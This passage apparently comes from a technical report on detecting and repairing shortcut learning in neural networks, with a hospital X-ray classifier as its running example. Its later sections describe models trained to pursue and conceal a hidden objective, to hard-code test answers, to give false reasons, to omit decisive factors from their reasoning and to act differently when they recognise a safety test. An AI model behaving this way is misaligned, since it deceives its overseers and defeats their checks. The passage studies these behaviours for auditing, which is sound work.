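Linhardt and colleagues tested PCA-EGEM on a language model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. For the repair, they used 2,000 reviews without it:

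| | Ordinary reviews | Sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| After PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The repair cost 2.3 percentage points on ordinary reviews and removed nearly all of a fault that the 2,000 reviews couldn't have revealed. (The model had mostly latched on to "fine" inside "unrefined". When they used "opinion" without "unrefined", it didn't learn the shortcut at all.)

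The image results were more mixed. On skin lesions with a coloured patch pasted beside them, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but it didn't remove the fault completely. Retraining the whole network on the same clean images made almost no difference, so training on images without a feature doesn't necessarily stop a network from relying on it. On mountain bike images with a grey border, no method improved on the original network, perhaps because the border had little effect to begin with.

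PCA-EGEM can also remove useful features. In the celebrity portraits, it helped the network find blond men, but the network found fewer blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. For these people, the network had probably relied on weaker clues, such as make-up, that PCA-EGEM pruned.

If the radiologists' sample contains no X-rays of a rare kind of pneumonia, the method cannot tell the features of that disease from a tag. This would worry a hospital more than the small loss of accuracy. The hospital would also have to keep tagged X-rays out of the sample, or the method would treat the tag as something the examples need.

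Nobody can tune the pruning strength properly, because measuring the benefit requires images with the unknown artifact. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on the user's own images by no more than 1% to 5%. They also suggest comparing the original and pruned models after deployment. An expert with access to the weights could run both and send radiologists the X-rays on which the two models disagree.

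### Repairs that retrain the network

A developer with the training data can remove what led the model to learn a shortcut. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used a method called SPIRE to do this for a network that detected tennis rackets. The network detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people, but 41.2% of those in photographs without them. When they hid the people in photographs that had both a person and a racket, the network's answer changed 63% of the time.

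SPIRE inserts or removes people or rackets in photographs and adds the edited copies to the training set until people are no more common with rackets than without them. It then retrains the network. Plumb and colleagues report that the retrained network was more accurate on photographs where the presence of people no longer helped. The method needs the training images and an outline of every object in them.

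Editing photographs can create a new shortcut. If developers cover people with grey boxes only in photographs that contain rackets, a grey box always indicates a racket. SPIRE is designed to balance the edited photographs to avoid this, but Plumb and colleagues admit that this isn't possible when editing can't change an image's label.

The X-ray vendor would have this problem, because editing a tag doesn't change whether the lung is sick. Suppose it adds a copy of each of its 8,000 training images, erasing the tag where there is one and adding it where there isn't. Tags are now equally common in images with and without pneumonia. But 3,600 of the 4,000 images with an erased tag show pneumonia, so any visible trace of the erasing predicts the disease 90% of the time. Covering the same corner in every image would avoid this.

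Some recent methods retrain less of the network or use fewer images. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) translates a medical network's features into named concepts, using a model that links medical images to text. Experts change one concept at a time to see which alter the prediction, and flag the spurious ones. Developers then retrain only the final part of the network, which turns concepts into a diagnosis.

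*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) shows that retraining on a few images can reduce a model's accuracy. A skin-lesion network scored 61.5% on clean images and 87.5% on images with coloured patches, a gap of 26 points. Retraining with 20 cleaned images narrowed the gap to 11.5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images to 53%. A-ClArC, a relative of P-ClArC that adds the artifact's direction to other images during retraining, narrowed the gap to 5 points, with 54.5% accuracy on clean images. Both narrowed the gap by making the network much worse on images with patches, and neither made it better at recognising lesions. The paper reports that its own method reduces the network's reliance on the patches with only 10 cleaned images.

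### The objection to patching

A black-box model remains a black box after it is patched. Rudin objects that pairing a black box with an explanation gives people two models to troubleshoot. A patch adds a third component that can fail. R-ClArC also needs a detector, which makes errors of its own.

A repair may also leave the network relying on another shortcut. Bareeva and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that partial retraining can increase reliance on unlabelled shortcuts. Retraining DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks on cropped images did not improve their performance on outside images, presumably because the networks had other shortcuts to use.

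Linhardt and colleagues point out that retraining on a small sample can teach a network new shortcuts, whereas pruning can only reduce its sensitivity. But pruning one shortcut can make another existing shortcut more important. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points for a tag, 2 for a visible bed rail and 2 for a cloudy lung. If pruning removes the tag's contribution, the bed rail's 2 points become half of the possible total instead of a quarter, so the bed rail will decide more cases.

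Delzer and Bender provide the most useful comparison of repairs. They tested five methods on data with few images and very strong spurious correlations, conditions that are probably closer to medical practice than those in most tests. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't, which supports patching. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images and adds them to the training data, so a hospital couldn't use it without the vendor. Bender helped develop that method, so researchers with no stake in it need to confirm the result.

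Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needs somebody to label which images contain the artifact. SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps, can supply those labels automatically, but it worked poorly when the artifact was complicated or when few images broke the pattern. The researchers also had trouble choosing settings reliably when there were so few exceptions. The vendor's test set has 200 X-rays that break the tag rule, but a small hospital might have only a handful.

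The classifier is still worth patching despite these problems. The radiologists can check a patch by repeating the test that exposed the fault, pasting the tag into the same 400 X-rays. If 12 answers change instead of 352, the patch has removed most of the tag's effect. They should then measure accuracy separately for tagged and untagged patients and search again for other faults, since the classifier may now rely more on the bed rail.

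A patch can also strengthen the case for replacing the model. Anders and colleagues suggest that P-ClArC is mainly valuable for giving a fairer estimate of how well a model works without the artifact. Suppose an interpretable model scores 86% and the vendor's model scores 90%. Rudin's stricter mandate wouldn't apply, because the interpretable model scores lower, but it would apply if removing the tag's influence cut the vendor's score to 75%.

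## Foundation models and language models that others have trained

The vendor of the hospital's classifier may not have trained all of it. Many companies now start with a foundation model that another organisation has trained on an enormous collection of text or images, then add a small model for their own task. Few organisations can afford to train a foundation model, so a fault in one can spread to many products whose makers did not cause it.

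Premise 1, that the people who check opaque models often cannot replace them, is therefore stronger here than anywhere else, but it needs qualifying because an interpretable language model of useful size now exists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Just before its output layer, the model splits its activations into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of their contributions. Julius Adebayo, who led the discouraging experiments with hospital tags, supervised the project.

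Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. These are small models, however, and Madsen and colleagues say only that their results suggest an interpretable frontier model is feasible, which implies that nobody has built one yet. The concept layer makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. A user can see that a concept raised a word's score, but the network that sets how active each concept is remains hard to follow. As of late 2026, there is an alternative worth considering for someone who needs a small language model, but not for someone whose product depends on the strongest models.

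### Clever Hans without labels

Developers usually train foundation models without labels for any particular task. The models learn to turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that related inputs get similar lists. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that these models can correctly represent images as similar, but based on irrelevant features.

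They started with PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with their captions. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the NIH, none of them showing COVID-19, with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 did. Then they trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH image in the test set, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who didn't have it. (The test set had only 25 such patients, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

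An ordinary relevance map explains a diagnosis, which PubMedCLIP doesn't give. Kauffmann and colleagues instead used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model finds two images similar. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity of x and x′ is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′).

BiLRP divides each of these numbers among the parts of its image, then multiplies the shares for every pair of parts, one from each image. Suppose each representation has two numbers and each X-ray has two parts, a printed label and the lungs. In the first X-ray, the first number is 4, with 3 from the label and 1 from the lungs, and the second number is 1, all from the lungs. In the second X-ray, the first number is 2, all from the label, and the second number is 2, all from the lungs. The similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. The two labels contribute 3 ×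 2 = 6 and the lungs in both images contribute 1 × 2 = 2. The remaining 1 × 2 = 2 comes from the lungs in the first X-ray paired with the label in the second.

BiLRP showed that the similarity PubMedCLIP computed for pairs of real COVID-19 X-rays came from text printed on both images. Comparing accuracy on the two image sources also reveals a problem, but it requires knowing which source each image came from. BiLRP needed neither that information nor a diagnostic classifier, so a developer could have run it before anyone built a product on PubMedCLIP.

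Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in three general image models. CLIP, which also learned from images and captions, matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, matched photographs of fish by the people holding them. To measure the effect on later uses, the researchers trained classifiers on each model's representations, then tested them on images where the unwanted feature no longer predicted the class. They added the logo to every image in the truck test, and for the fish test they kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes.

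| Model behind the classifier | Task | Original test images | Unwanted feature no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP after repair | Trucks | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Network trained with labels | Trucks | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | Fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on the fish photographs with people, too much to explain by the difficulty of the photographs alone. They may be harder, since the network trained with labels also lost two points on them. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, and printed text often helps to match an image with its caption. If they are right, collecting more photographs won't solve the problem.

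One repair to CLIP removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. This is more efficient than patching each product separately, because every classifier built on the repaired copy benefits. But the repair would be a bad one for a product that has to read street signs, and a company can make it only if it has the model's weights.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a fault with no specific location, a kind that ordinary maps show badly. D2Neighbors, a simple model for factory inspection, flags a product when its photograph differs too much from photographs of defect-free ones. They added a step to the relevance calculation that separates coarse from fine image detail, and the resulting map showed that part of the score came from fine detail all over the background. When they switched to better resizing software, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the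 model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image first restored performance to about its original level. An inspector worried about one scanner's graininess could try the same kind of map.

### Putting names to internal features

BiLRP explains one pair of images at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to index a whole model. A second model, which handles both images and text, gives each neuron in the first a vector that represents its meaning. An inspector could search the resulting database for neurons related to watermarks, or compare what two models have learned, without examining thousands of neurons by hand. The index depends on the quality of the second model, though. If that model responds more to the people than to the fish, as CLIP does, the index may well describe a fish detector badly.

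A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers who study language models commonly use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features that are easier to name. A basic version turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs the activations as ĥ = Vf + c. Training minimises

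‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty λ keeps most features at zero. A person or another language model names a feature by reading the passages where that feature is strongest. If those passages are all about baking, the label might be "recipes".

SAEs can miss concepts, and somebody has to interpret each feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. In their method, the NLA, one copy of the language model describes an activation in words and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description. They train both to make the reconstruction accurate. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues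 advise users to look for general themes and to give more weight to claims that recur over several words.

### A model with a planted objective

The best-known test of explanation tools on a language model is an auditing game, in which investigators look for a fault someone else has planted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a separate network that rates answers during training, and it can have its own biases.

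According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers prepare a model of this kind by first training it on invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and, more harmfully, an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then train the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

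*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who didn't know about the objective investigated Marks and colleagues' model, and three found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools or kind of access made the difference. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times with different tools.

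Those repetitions suggest that training data mattered a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite experiments by Bricken and colleagues (2025), in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the early training data directly, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents who could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later data and mostly searched there instead.

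Agents with an NLA could find the objective without any training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. The NLA result is good for white-box access, but the agents with NLAs didn't find significantly more of the individual biases. The descriptions from NLAs for a later layer also never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers.

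### Interpretability tools against plain questioning

A test with a single planted objective might suit one tool by chance, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained half the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them, by one of two methods, not to disclose it.

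An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could do besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
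| Steer the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a separate language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. None of the three needs access to the weights, but all need an interface that lets the auditor control the conversation's format, which many chat products don't offer.

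White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sometimes the agent couldn't use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and the SAE revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, though a human programmer might have made better use of the clue.

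In one case, scepticism towards AI regulation, the SAE clearly helped. On one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the SAE. But it found it in 15 with either of two prompting tools, so an auditor without the weights could have done even better.

How well questioning works depends on whether the model describes itself accurately. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled this directly. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false one, and a third had no training in giving reasons. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest:

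| What the agent saw | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and gradient-based attributions | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking for reasons worked best when the reasons were true and slightly worsened results when they were false. Attributions from relevance patching helped in every column. They helped even more with naming the facts in the rule, which an inspector must do to choose an intervention test. Most of the remaining errors probably came from wrong thresholds. SAE features added nothing, and Zhong and colleagues found that these features carried almost no information about which facts affected the decision.

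*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar evidence from medicine, where an AI agent audited 163 clinical language models with planted biases. Without white-box tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias. An auditor can't know beforehand how readily a model will do so, and finding no bias through questioning alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, especially if its developer trained it to keep something confidential.

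### Faults that nobody planted

Tests on planted faults may overstate how well white-box tools work on faults that arise by accident. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusual content in its activations, such as content about reward-model bias during a conversation about omelettes. Accidental faults may not leave this kind of trace.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied accidental ones. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

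1. Give a language model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new answers each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent model judge how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to describe a short function, randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model got it wrong in 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

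This intervention test needs only query access and costs about $1 to $2 per investigation. If the hospital used a language model to summarise referral letters, it could run the same kind of test by changing the patient's sex or the referring clinic's name in a letter and comparing 30 summaries of each version.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools helped another AI model predict the effect of an edit. The predictor received the conversation and the proposed edit, and could query an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three made its predictions more accurate. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. The NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

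The predictor already had a hypothesis to judge, whereas inspectors arguably want tools mainly to suggest one. Anthropic used NLA descriptions for that purpose when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, suggesting that it was treating Russian as the user's real language. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

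Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three other published NLA cases. They are probably right that the NLA wasn't essential. It may still have saved time by showing the auditors which guess to check first, but nobody has measured that. Confirming the guess required Anthropic's training data, which its customers don't have.

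### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike most explanations, this text comes before the answer and can influence it. Anyone with query access can read it if the provider displays it, but it may leave out what decided the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question, and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, though the study tried only one kind of hint. It also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and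 found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model by now, but this pattern is bad for inspectors, because using a helpful hint is Clever Hans behaviour and the model's stated reasoning rarely revealed it.

Newer models can also leave out the factor that decided their answer. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions contain a line of code that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Without the line, it always gives an odd number. The NLA descriptions did mention the reward, but deleting the line and asking again is enough to show its effect.

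Other omissions are harder to check this way. A model may, for instance, recognise that it is taking a safety test and behave differently as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Opus 4.6 on 16 standard tests. On ten of them, NLA descriptions suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. These rates are rough, because the same method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use interpretability tools for questions like this in system cards, the reports published with new models, and mostly hedge about how far to trust the tools. That caution seems right, since there is no record of what the model "believed" to check the results against.

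Training can make models better at explaining themselves, though perhaps without giving them special insight into themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models improved a lot and did about as well as a much stronger model that only read the conversation. But when the researchers trained two small models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. An inspector may therefore learn as much from a well-informed outside model as from the model under inspection.

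Stated reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is roughly how much someone can learn about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A company that checked its product by reading an older model's reasoning would have to retest that method before switching to Astra.
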